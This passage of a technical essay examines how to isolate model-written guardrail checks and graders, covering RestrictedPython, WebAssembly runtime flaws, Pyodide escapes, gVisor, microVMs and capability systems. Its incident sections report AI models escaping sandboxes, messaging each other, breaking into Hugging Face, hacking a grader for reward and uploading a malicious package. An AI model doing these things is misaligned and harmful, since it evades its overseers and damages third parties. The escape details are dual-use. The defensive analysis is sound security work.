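LiteLLM changed its restrictions on guardrail code but still relies on language-level restrictions to contain it. In April 2026 it adopted RestrictedPython, which Agenta had already abandoned, according to Agenta's vulnerability record published that February. RestrictedPython was still an improvement on the deny-list, but LiteLLM now needs every function it offers to guardrails to be safe even when an attacker calls it, a requirement Agenta failed to meet. LiteLLM also has to keep up with flaws in RestrictedPython, including one published in July 2026.

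In LiteLLM's defence, only administrators are supposed to write its guardrails, and Obsidian Security advises operators to treat the administrator role as equivalent to access to the server. Administrators can already make the proxy start programs through another, intended route, so escaping the guardrail sandbox gives a legitimate administrator little new power. On this view, protection depends mostly on controlling who becomes an administrator, and the language restrictions mainly catch mistakes.

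That defence would no longer work if an administrator installed guardrails that a model had written. The credential would be valid and the role check would pass even if somebody else's text had influenced the code. RestrictedPython would then be the main barrier between that code and the company's keys.

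## What does WebAssembly isolate, and what does it leave open?

In LiteLLM, a custom guardrail runs in the same memory that holds the proxy's keys. WebAssembly lets an operator run a check inside the checker's process but with its own memory. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browser makers designed so that web pages could run demanding programs at close to full speed, and developers now use it on servers too. A developer compiles a program written in a language such as C or Rust into a WebAssembly module. A runtime, such as Wasmtime, then translates the module into machine code and runs it.

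### How a module stays inside its memory

A module keeps its data in one continuous block of memory, with addresses that start at zero. Suppose the module asks for `n` bytes at address `i`, plus a fixed offset `k` written into the instruction, and the block is `L` bytes long. The runtime permits the access only if

```
i + k + n ≤ L
```

Every address a WebAssembly module can use is a position in its own block of memory, so it cannot refer to the checker's memory. If the block is 65,536 bytes long, a four-byte read at address 65,532 with no offset ends at the last byte and succeeds. The same read at 65,533 would go one byte past the end, so the runtime stops the module.

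The runtime also restricts which instruction can run next. A jump can go only to the start or end of a block of code that contains it. When a module chooses which function to call as it runs, the runtime first checks that the function exists and accepts the right types of value. The runtime stores return addresses outside the module's memory, where the module can't overwrite them.

No WebAssembly instruction opens a file, connects to a network or reads the clock. A module can do these things only by calling functions that the host supplied when it loaded the module. For GuardAgent's hospital rule, the host wouldn't need to supply any functions. It could copy the two lists of databases into the module's memory, call the comparison function and read back a 0 or a 1. A hostile version of this check could still return the wrong answer, but it would have no function for sending patient records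 anywhere or looking up the hospital's passwords.

The bounds check protects the host from the module, but it doesn't protect one part of the module from another. If a C program writes past the end of a list, it will overwrite whatever comes next in the module's block of memory, and the runtime will allow it because the address is still inside that block. The overwritten data might include the verdict, or the number of the function the program is about to call. A hostile agent log could therefore exploit a bug in a C program and change its verdict without accessing memory outside the module. If the operator reuses one copy of the module for several customers, the bug might also expose data left over from an earlier case. Starting a fresh copy for each case removes most of the risk of exposing earlier data.

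### Files, time and memory

Many programs need more from the host than a check does. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of host functions for things like files, clocks and network connections. It controls access through capabilities. For example, the host can give the module a particular directory, perhaps read-only, and the module can open only what that directory contains.

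Host functions are ordinary code and can have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) describes a flaw in Wasmtime that let a module alter files it had read-only access to, and gives it a severity of 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), published three weeks later, describes another way for a module to overwrite read-only files, with a severity of 6.5. A third flaw let modules escape the filesystem restrictions altogether, and RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates it at 8.8. All three flaws involve file access. A check that receives its data directly doesn't need a directory, and such flaws pose little risk if the operator doesn't supply one.

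A module can also do harm by running forever. Wasmtime offers two ways to stop it. With fuel, the host gives the module a budget that its instructions use up, so the same program always stops at the same point. With epochs, the host advances a counter at regular intervals, and the module stops once the counter passes a deadline. Epochs add less overhead than fuel, but the stopping point varies. The operator has to choose one and turn it on. A 2022 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* notes that epochs are off by default.

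Memory limits have to cover the memory the host allocates for a module as well as the module's own. GitLab's list includes a 2026 flaw that let a module make the host allocate arbitrarily large amounts of memory by calling WASI functions. The module could stay within its own limit and still crash the checker. According to the advisory text in NixOS's security tracker, every version of Wasmtime had settings to prevent this, but only version 42 and later set them by default.

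### Running Python inside a module

GuardAgent writes its checks in Python. The usual way to run Python in WebAssembly is to compile the Python interpreter, a C program, into a module that reads the check as text. This deals with one of Stinner's objections to Python sandboxes, that a bug anywhere in the interpreter's C code could let hostile Python break into the host process. Inside a module, such a bug can corrupt only the module's memory.

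An operator can compile the Python interpreter for WASI and run it in Wasmtime. Pyodide is a popular alternative that runs in a JavaScript program. Its developers build it with Emscripten, a compiler that also generates JavaScript code to stand in for the operating system. For instance, Python code that saves a file may write to an imitation filesystem in memory. Pyodide includes the standard library, supports packages such as NumPy and pandas, and takes only a few lines of code to add to a product.

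In a browser, the JavaScript around Pyodide can do only what the browser allows a web page to do, but on a server it may have all the rights of the program that contains it. Moving Pyodide from a browser to a server therefore keeps the memory isolation but may remove the restrictions on everything outside the module.

### Seven products that relied on Pyodide

Tokarev and Pearl (2026), researchers at the security company Cyera, examined seven products that used Pyodide to run Python. They report in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* that they escaped the sandbox in all seven. Each product blocked certain Python modules or functions, usually with a deny-list. But the runtime around Python still contained functions that could make the host run code, and the restrictions didn't cover every way of calling them.

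| Product | What it does | Host | Identifier and severity | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n8n | Automates workflows | Node.js | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Moved Python to external runners |
| Grist | Spreadsheets with Python formulas | Node.js | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Terrarium | Runs code from users or models | Node.js | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | Archived without a fix |
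| smolagents' WASM executor | Runs Python written by agents | Deno | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Removed |
| langchain-sandbox | Runs Python for AI applications | Deno | None | Archived |
| stlite | Packages data applications | Node.js, as an option | None | No code change |
| cibuildwheel | Builds and tests Python packages | Node.js | None | No code change |

Several of these do the same job as the engine that runs GuardAgent's programs, though none is a safety checker. Terrarium and smolagents' executor ran code that a language model had written. cibuildwheel resembles a grader because it runs a package's tests. A hostile test could reach any publishing keys the job holds.

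The researchers did not break WebAssembly's memory isolation. Tokarev and Pearl say it still protected the module's memory, but doesn't limit calls to functions the host has deliberately made available. The products' developers had given the module functions that could act outside it, then tried to stop Python from using them. Without those functions, hostile Python would have had nothing to call, however many Python modules it imported.

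The host determined what the escaped code could do. Node.js normally lets JavaScript use files, start programs and read environment variables without asking for permission, so the code gained the rights of the whole service. In n8n, anyone who could edit a workflow could reach the passwords and keys that the process held for connected services. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), the vulnerability record for Grist, states that "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier". But Grist had other sandboxes, and the flaw affected only servers whose administrators had selected Pyodide.

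Deno, an alternative to Node.js, makes the operator grant permission for each kind of access. Code that escapes from Pyodide reaches Deno but can do only what those permissions allow, so Deno is a useful second barrier if the permissions are narrow. The default settings in smolagents let Deno start other programs so that agents could use their tools, which let escaped code start programs too. Grist's new version gave Deno access to environment variables, where services often keep their keys. In langchain-sandbox, Tokarev and Pearl found a way to run commands without Deno's permission to start programs.

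The smolagents executor was separate from the local Python sandbox that researchers escaped in 2025. Hugging Face intended the executor to keep a model's Python code away from the main application, and developers had to choose it instead of the default. Hugging Face removed the executor in the first half of 2026.

Terrarium had two vulnerabilities that are easy to confuse because both have a severity of 9.3. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, traced CVE-2026-5752 to the way Terrarium set up a JavaScript object that sandboxed code could see. Tokarev and Pearl say that Cohere, the company behind Terrarium, fixed this flaw in version 1.0.1 and then archived the project, although BeyondMachines' *Critical Unpatched Sandbox Escape in Cohere AI Terrarium Allows Root Code Execution* told users that no patch would come. The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-61522,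 is the Pyodide weakness that Terrarium shared with the other six products. Version 1.0.1, the last security release, still has this weakness, so an operator who installed it would still be running a sandbox with a known escape.

Terrarium was meant to run in a container, which limits the damage. BeyondMachines describes an attacker running commands with administrator rights "on the host system", whereas CERT/CC says the attacker would have those rights inside the container. That is still serious, particularly if the container holds credentials or other users' data, but it's not the same as controlling the host system.

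Tokarev and Pearl found escapes in all seven products they tested. This result is better read as strong evidence against one design than as a failure rate for Pyodide. In that design, Python restrictions are the only barrier between untrusted code and a powerful host. After their first two discoveries, Tokarev and Pearl looked specifically for other products that used it, and they did not test all the projects they found.

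The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel made no changes because they considered isolation the responsibility of whoever deploys their software. Tokarev and Pearl think a library can reasonably take this position if its documentation says so clearly. The position is fair for stlite, which normally runs an application that its own developer wrote and by default keeps Python in a more restricted part of the desktop program. It is harder to justify for a product that advertises a sandbox for untrusted code.

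Tokarev and Pearl recommend dealing with the cause by removing the powerful functions from the compiled module wherever the product doesn't need them. They also recommend giving the host few permissions and running it in a separate process or container, which would help even if the developers had missed one of these functions.

### When the runtime itself is wrong

WebAssembly's memory isolation depends on the runtime translating each module correctly into machine code. Wasmtime uses a compiler called Cranelift for this by default. A bug in Cranelift may produce machine code that checks one address and then uses another.

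GitLab's list includes an example from 2023. In ordinary WebAssembly, the address `i` and the offset `k` are both 32-bit numbers, so their sum is always below 2^33, or 8 GiB. On the processors found in most servers, Cranelift could wrongly produce a 35-bit address, up to 32 GiB from the start of the block. By default, Wasmtime protected only about the first 6 GB, so a module could read or change memory that belonged to something else.

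The advisories from late 2025 were much milder. Alex Crichton, one of Wasmtime's maintainers, gave "low" as the highest severity of any flaw fixed in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11* (Crichton, 2025) and in his notices for the 7 October and 24 October releases.

The Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, then started using language models to search for flaws. Its *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports 12 advisories in one day, three times the total for 2025. The models had found 11 of the flaws in a three-week search. Two of these allowed a module to escape, each with a severity of 9.0, but neither affected Cranelift on ordinary x86-64 servers. One was in Winch, a newer compiler that users have to select, and the other was in Cranelift on ARM64, a processor design common in phones and some cloud servers. According to the advisory text in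 JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, the default settings protected ARM64 users because a defence against a different kind of attack also blocked this one.

The ARM64 flaw was in the rules that Cranelift uses to translate instructions. Researchers had mathematically verified an older version of those rules, but version 32 introduced the bug, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match the new code. When the team updated the model, the verification flagged the bug.

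The team found nothing new in the last week of its search, but in October the maintainers disclosed two more serious escapes, both in Cranelift and both with a severity of 9.9, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). One affected every type of processor, though only on older release lines, including three that the team had patched in April. The other affected only ARM64 and had been there since 2020, according to vuln.today's *Wasmtime*. Another Cranelift flaw followed on 4 December, which OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) lists with a severity of 9.8. It affects the versions that fixed the October flaws, so operators who updated then have to update again.

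Keeping up with fixes also requires staying on a supported release line. Wasmtime supports most lines for two months and long-term lines for two years. One long-term line lost support in August 2026 and received no fix for the October flaws.

These flaws are a little like vm2's repeated repairs, but Wasmtime's maintainers found most of the April flaws themselves, and no attacks using the October flaws had been reported when The Hacker News covered them. A WebAssembly runtime also has a smaller and better-defined body of code that must be correct. It has to enforce a short set of rules about memory, jumps and calls, whereas a JavaScript sandbox has to anticipate every link between objects in the language.

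To use either October flaw, an attacker must also get Wasmtime to compile a module they control. That is a real danger for a cloud service that runs its customers' modules, or for a checker that compiles a model's C or Rust code. But when a check is written in Python, the operator compiles the interpreter in advance, and the interpreter reads the check as text. An attacker who controls only the Python code can't choose the module's instructions, so they would have much more trouble triggering a compiler flaw. They may still be able to exploit the flaws in WASI, since a Python program can open and change files through the interpreter.

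If a module escapes, the consequences depend on which process the runtime is in. Developers often build Wasmtime into a larger program, so the escaped code runs in the same process as that program's keys and customer data. An operator can avoid this by running Wasmtime in a separate process that has few permissions and no secrets.

### Could WebAssembly trap a malicious check permanently?

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for WebAssembly. The paper proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a guardrail for AI agents that trade or do other financial work. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the capital available that day. Aristotle, a model from Harmonic AI, translates the rules into Lean 4, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. When an agent proposes a trade, the system turns it into a statement to prove. The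 trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that it obeys the rules.

Rashie would run both the Lean software and the agent's tools as WebAssembly modules. According to the paper, even if an attacker corrupted the translation and created a malicious proof, the proof's execution would remain "permanently trapped within the WASM sandbox". The paper supports this claim with a blog post comparing ways to sandbox code. It reports no test of the sandbox, and its roadmap leaves WebAssembly to a second phase.

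Wasmtime's maintainers fixed five flaws with severities of 9.0 or more between April and December 2026, which is enough to reject "permanently". WebAssembly's rules forbid jumps to arbitrary places, but the runtime has to enforce them correctly, and the October flaw on ARM64 let a module jump to code of the attacker's choice. That flaw contradicts Rashie's further claim that WebAssembly makes it "mathematically impossible" to hijack the order in which a program's instructions run.

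A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. Rashie's roadmap gives the Lean module no access to files or the network, and a proof checker needs almost no host functions, since it takes a statement and returns yes or no. Hostile code would need a flaw in the runtime to get out. Such a flaw would be somewhat easier to exploit than with a Python check, because the roadmap calls for compiling the generated Lean for the sandbox instead of passing it as text to a ready-made interpreter. Someone who influenced the Lean code might therefore have some control over the module's instructions. Most attackers would probably still fail, provided the bank kept its runtime up to date.

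The agent's tools are harder to contain. A tool that places trades needs a function from the host to do so. Malicious code that took over the tool could call that function without escaping the sandbox, just as malicious Python in n8n and Grist used functions that the host had left accessible.

An attack on the proof checker doesn't have to involve an escape either. Rashie acknowledges that a hidden instruction might cause Aristotle to translate a forbidden action into a term that the rules permit. The kernel would then correctly verify the wrong statement, the module would return its approval as usual, and the bank would make the forbidden trade.

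## How much do containers, gVisor and virtual machines add?

A WebAssembly module can run inside the checker's own process. Containers, gVisor and virtual machines run the check outside it and use the operating system or the processor to limit what the check can reach. All three run ordinary Python almost unchanged, so they suit a checker like GuardAgent. They differ mainly in which software handles the request when the check tries to use something outside its own memory, such as a file.

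### Opening one file

Suppose a model-written check calls Python's `open` function to read a list of permitted databases. Python can't read the disk directly, so it makes a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The processor pauses the program and switches to the kernel's code. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the program's account may read it, and returns a number that the program uses to refer to the file.

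In an ordinary container, such as one started by Docker, the host's kernel handles this call. A container is a group of normal processes with a restricted view of the machine. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, described how this works in a July 2026 talk covered by The Stack, a technology news site. Namespaces limit which files, processes and networks the check can access, so the path it opens is within the container's own directories. Control groups cap its memory and processor time. The seccomp filter that Stinner recommended can block particular system calls, but it has to allow `open` because Python opens files just to start up.

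If the checker runs on the same machine as the generated code, it uses the same kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, implemented by a great deal of code, and one exploitable mistake in the part that hostile code can reach can be enough for it to escape a container. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a design for running agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, calls for stronger isolation than an ordinary container for generated code.

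gVisor, which Google developed, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When the check calls `open`, gVisor intercepts the call, and its own code looks up the path and checks the permissions. It may still need the host to supply the file, but then gVisor makes the request itself, and it uses far fewer kinds of system call than Linux offers. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few calls can trigger.

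A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs microVMs, which leave out most of the emulated hardware found in a full virtual machine. Kata Containers runs each small group of containers in its own lightweight virtual machine. In both, the guest kernel handles the `open` call, which normally never reaches the host's kernel. If the file's contents are not yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel sends a read request to its virtual disk, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor fetches the data.

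When code runs in a virtual machine, the processor translates every memory address the guest uses through tables that only the host can change, so even an attacker who controls the guest kernel has no address for the checker's memory. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw, in the virtualization software or in the virtual disk and network devices.

Bhardwaj argued that microVMs are the best of the three for running agents' code, while accepting that escape is still possible. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, makes much the same argument but adds that security also depends on how well the particular product is built. Both have developed microVM sandboxes, so neither is neutral, but their reasoning is sound because an attacker who breaks the guest kernel still faces another barrier.

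### What the isolation costs

An ordinary container adds very little to the time a system call takes, because the host's kernel handles it directly. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor, memory allocation 2.5 times as long, and opening a file 216 times as long. Opening a file was especially slow because the tested version of gVisor passed requests for the host's files to a separate helper process. gVisor's developers have since reworked this part, so the last figure is probably much too high for current versions. Narasimha still warns that programs making many system calls run more slowly in gVisor.

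Even the old figure, a 216-fold slowdown, is tolerable for a short check. Suppose Python opens 500 files as it starts, and each takes two microseconds in an ordinary container, for a total of one millisecond. With the slowdown, that becomes about a fifth of a second. Comparing two lists of databases then needs hardly any system calls, so it runs at close to full speed.

A microVM adds most of its delay at startup. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reported that a microVM could begin running application code within 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 MB of extra memory. One host could start up to 150 of them per second. Once a microVM is running, its guest kernel handles most system calls without involving the host, so they take about as long as usual. The virtual disk was much slower, with a guest managing around 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more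 than 340,000, but a check that receives its data at startup needs little from the disk.

These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to write a check. GuardAgent with GPT-4 took 45.4 seconds per hospital case, so a 125-millisecond start would add about 0.3%, plus the time to load Python.

A grader used in training has to run far more programs. At 150 starts per second, one host would need nearly two hours just to start a new microVM for each of a million programs. An operator can spread the starts over many hosts or keep a pool of sandboxes already running, as Narasimha suggests. He also says each sandbox should serve only one session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry one user's data to the next.

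Speed is therefore a weak reason to run a model-written check in an ordinary container. Deployment limits can be a better reason, because microVMs need access to the processor's virtualization features, which some rented cloud machines don't provide. gVisor can run without those features, so it is a reasonable choice for an operator who can't use microVMs.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft isolated their graders

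OpenAI's 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes a gVisor sandbox for testing programs written by a model. The sandbox had to stop these programs from altering the host, installing anything lasting, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. OpenAI chose gVisor to protect the host because an ordinary container can share resources with the machine it runs on. To protect the rest of the network, it added firewall rules that blocked every connection in or out except those needed to control the experiment. The public test harness, *human-eval*, does not include this sandbox, so users have to supply their own.

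Microsoft's hosted Python grader gives the customer's code no network access, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space, one processor core and two minutes to finish. OpenAI's sets the same limits except that it allows two cores. Neither company's guide names the technology that separates the code from the host, so a customer can't tell how hard it would be for the code to escape.

Both companies also install a fixed set of Python packages in advance, including numpy and pandas, so the sandbox never has to download anything. OpenAI's own evaluation sandboxes did download packages in 2026, with serious consequences.

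OpenAI is closing its version in stages. It plans to shut down its evaluation platform, including the platform's graders, on 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Active fine-tuning customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The page directs evaluation customers to Promptfoo, a testing tool that developers usually run on their own machines. Customers who move a Python grader there may have to isolate its code themselves, which OpenAI used to do for them. Microsoft's guide still documents its grader and gives no retirement date.

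### When code got out of a virtual machine

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's computer, could escape a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* attributes the escape to CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program gain more rights than it should have. Once out, the agent could have reached login keys and cloud credentials on the Mac.

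The brief doesn't report a failure of virtualization itself, though the headline suggests one. A Mac doesn't run the Linux kernel, so the flaw must have been in the guest. Control of the guest kernel should not by itself give access to the Mac. Accomplish AI advised people running the agent locally to restrict which folders it could use, which suggests that folders shared with the Mac helped the agent get out. If so, the case mainly shows the risk of sharing files with a virtual machine.

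Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, before the brief appeared. Anthropic reportedly changed Cowork to run in the cloud by default, but people who ran it on their own computers remained exposed.

OpenAI's tests provide stronger evidence that code can escape a virtual machine. The company used its strongest models to attack its own containment and described the results in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), the models combined several software flaws to escape from lightweight virtual machines and run code on the hosts. They also found ways to pass information between virtual machines that were supposed to be isolated, although most of these were slow and hard to use.

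OpenAI then worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, to fix flaws found in the tests. The attacking models had therefore found weaknesses in all three kinds of isolation software. DIGIT's account doesn't compare how hard each was to break, so it gives no reason to prefer an ordinary container.

The models had far more help than most attackers would. OpenAI told them to look for weaknesses, gave some of them source code and documentation, and let them use hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Someone who plants a sentence on a web page to influence GuardAgent has no such help. A model in training is more worrying because it may run code in thousands of sandboxes and can try something different in each. An operator who grades a frontier model's programs should assume that the model could find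 a new flaw.

### When the network was the way out

Most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved the network. Prasakis distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with its host from its boundary with other machines. A microVM strengthens the boundary with the host, but it doesn't control which network connections are allowed.

Prasakis reports that Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, uses Firecracker. Customers can limit a sandbox to a list of approved servers, but AIR, a security company, found that data could still leave. An approved server could inadvertently pass the data to an attacker's server, without the sandbox contacting that server directly. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that AIR had informed Vercel, which needed time to work out a fix. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but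 couldn't rule it out. Customers with sensible lists could still have been exposed, so the fault was in the filter rather than in their configuration.

The Hugging Face incident was a mixture of both. OpenAI had disabled internet access in many of its sandboxes but let them download software packages through Artifactory, a service with its own internet connection. Models found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Two weeks earlier, Bhardwaj had explained in his talk how microVMs keep hostile code away from the host, but The Stack points out that the models initially got out through the package service.

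OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw forbidden internet access and some of the messages in late May. In early July, the models' activity made Artifactory fail, and the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not know how significant the earlier activity was, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the models were back on the internet, and within days they broke into Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

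Artifactory had real vulnerabilities, some previously unknown, but they mattered so much because OpenAI had connected supposedly offline sandboxes to an online service. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the connection was unnecessary, since someone outside the sandbox could have put the required packages in a read-only location.

OpenAI's investigation also found that a model had attacked the software testing it. The model's training task was to recreate a software package. Instead, it exploited an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface to obtain the original package, submitted a copy and received a high reward. This is much closer to a watched agent compromising its checker than the cases at CodeRabbit or LiteLLM, where people wrote the hostile code. OpenAI does not report that the model took over the grader's machine.

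The four incidents in Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* are clearer examples of configuration error. Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

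Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. That criticism is fair. A stronger sandbox would still not have prevented the break-ins if it had left the same connection open.

On 20 September, another configuration error at OpenAI gave a research model limited internet access. The error was in the settings for DNS, the system that turns names such as website addresses into numerical network addresses. DIGIT reports that monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated the vulnerabilities and strengthened its containment.

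### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already tightened its rules in August. SecurityWeek reports that all workloads running code from models or other untrusted sources had to use stronger sandboxes, and that breaking into one workload should no longer be enough to reach the internet or internal networks. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the sandboxing requirement also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. A grader fits that description even if it only reads the model's answer, because a specially written answer could exploit a flaw in the code that reads it and take over the grader.

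After the September failure, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). The security tests support ending access rather than limiting it. DIGIT writes that the attacking models found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that offered the training systems limited internet connectivity.

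*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes the new arrangement. Training is offline, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A central control can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, so they aren't directly comparable with the two and a half hours. In September, more than two hours passed between the detection and the end of the run, so a faster switch would have helped only if someone had used it promptly. The automatic stop addresses that delay more directly, provided that the monitoring detects the connection.

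### What a short check needs

A check that compares the databases a nurse is allowed to use with those in a query needs no network, shared folders or credentials. So the operator can remove many of the routes that mattered in 2026 instead of guarding them.

| Failure | Type | Consequence for a check with no network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | Kernel flaw, probably combined with shared folders | Share no folders and install kernel fixes |
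| Virtual machine escapes in OpenAI's tests | Isolation flaws | Still a risk, so keep secrets off the host |
| Vercel Sandbox | Flaw in the network filter | No approved server to carry data out |
| OpenAI's package service | Software flaws and a poor network design | Install packages in advance |
| Anthropic's security tests | Configuration error | Test that the network is really absent |
| OpenAI's DNS failure | Configuration error | Provide no DNS service |

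Removing network access is safer than filtering traffic. An operator can start a microVM without a virtual network card, or give a container a network namespace with no outside connection. The checker can still pass in the case data and collect the verdict, as it can with a WebAssembly module.

Somebody could still connect the network by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's tests. The operator should try to connect from inside the sandbox after every change to its settings, and refuse to run checks if the attempt succeeds. The network tests in Rabin and colleagues' checklist are a good place to start.

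Testing the settings won't reveal an unknown flaw in gVisor or a virtual machine monitor, so the operator has to install fixes promptly and limit what escaped code could reach. The easiest way to limit this is to run checks on a separate machine that holds no model keys or customer records. That machine's network access should also be narrow, since escaped code could use it. If the host also runs checks for other customers, an escape could expose their data.

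The operator also has to keep credentials out of the sandbox, which Langfuse at first failed to do. Narasimha's example configuration turns off the credential that Kubernetes supplies by default, runs the code without administrator rights and makes the main filesystem read-only.

For a check that compares two lists, gVisor or a microVM set up this way is probably enough if an attacker can influence the code only through text on a web page. The attacker would have to get the model to write an exploit for an up-to-date sandbox, usually without seeing whether it worked. When a grader runs a frontier model's own programs, the attacker is more capable and has more attempts, so a microVM on a host without secrets is the better choice, along with monitoring that can stop the run.

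## What do capability systems change?

In a capability system, code starts with no rights and can act only on what somebody has given it. An operator who runs a check in a microVM instead still has to find and remove everything the check shouldn't have.

Ordinary operating systems rely on ambient authority instead, so a program can open a file by name whenever its account has permission. The program cannot specify on whose behalf it is opening the file, which can cause problems even when none of the code is hostile.

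### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there collected statistics about how people used its programming language and saved them in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the file that held Tymshare's billing records, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

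The compiler had two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own permission, and couldn't specify which one to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. He finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to its own directory, but some users had good reason to put output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two sets of rights, but some applications soon needed more than two.

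A capability solves this by combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user couldn't supply one for the billing file without already having it. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, which developed the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he had relevant experience but also a reason to favor capabilities.

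### The nurse's check as a deputy

GuardAgent's check on the nurse could become a confused deputy too. Suppose the hospital runs it under a service account that can read all ten databases. The check runs with the hospital's authority, but the names it handles come from the nurse's question and the watched agent's log. A model might write code that opens each requested database to confirm that a column exists, including the diagnosis database, which the nurse can't open. The check would then have diagnosis records in its memory and might print some of them when it explains why it denied the request.

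Under capability rules, the checker would give the check three pieces of data: the user's role, the names of the databases requested and the permission table. The check could return only "allow" or "deny". It could compare the word "diagnosis" with the entries in the table, but the word would not give it access to the database.

Restricting the check's output also helps. GuardAgent returns detailed reasons along with its verdict, and free text can carry anything the check has read. A two-way verdict carries one bit, so a thousand runs could reveal at most 125 bytes through the verdicts. This restriction matters most for checks that must read patient records to reach a decision. If the hospital wants reasons, the check could return one from a fixed list or point to an item in the original request.

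### Who enforces the rule

Operating systems can enforce capabilities through the references they already give to programs. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum* page describes a framework that attaches finer rights to file descriptors, the numbers Unix programs use to refer to open files. It also adds a "capability mode" in which a process can no longer use global namespaces, such as file paths. Because Python opens many files as it starts, an operator could start Python, load the modules a check needs, and open the permission table for reading only, then enter capability mode and run the check. *Capsicum*, a paper by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes adapting standard FreeBSD utilities and the Chromium browser to use the framework, so existing software can benefit if somebody converts it.

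seL4 is a small kernel built around capabilities from the start. A program needs one for every kernel object it uses, and seL4's developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code matches its specification. The proof doesn't establish that whoever set up the system handed out sensible capabilities.

CHERI puts capabilities in the processor. A program uses references instead of ordinary memory addresses, and each reference includes the limits of the memory it covers and what the program may do there. The processor checks these limits and permissions on every access, and a hidden tag prevents ordinary instructions from forging a reference. This could stop many of the memory errors that Stinner worried about in Python's C code, but C code without memory errors could still open a file for hostile Python code.

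Programming languages can enforce the rule through object references. In the object-capability model, which Mark Miller developed in his 2006 doctoral thesis, code gains authority only by holding a reference to an object that provides it. Hardened JavaScript applies this model to ordinary JavaScript. According to npm's page for SES, the library that implements it, code runs in compartments that have no ambient authority by default and can't, for example, make web requests. In an example on the Hardened JavaScript site, a compartment receives a function for printing and nothing else that could affect the outside world. The `lockdown` command also freezes the standard objects that compartments share, so that code in one can't alter them to affect another. Agoric, a company that uses the system, tells developers to freeze their own objects too before passing them across a trust boundary.

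vm2 also ran untrusted JavaScript inside the host process, and researchers repeatedly found links from one object to another that led out of it. Hardened JavaScript makes the objects at the other end of those links harmless, so its developers have less to hide. It is a better design, but a compartment still shares a process with the checker, so endless loops and bugs in the JavaScript engine remain a danger.

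| System | What enforces the rule | What the operator has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
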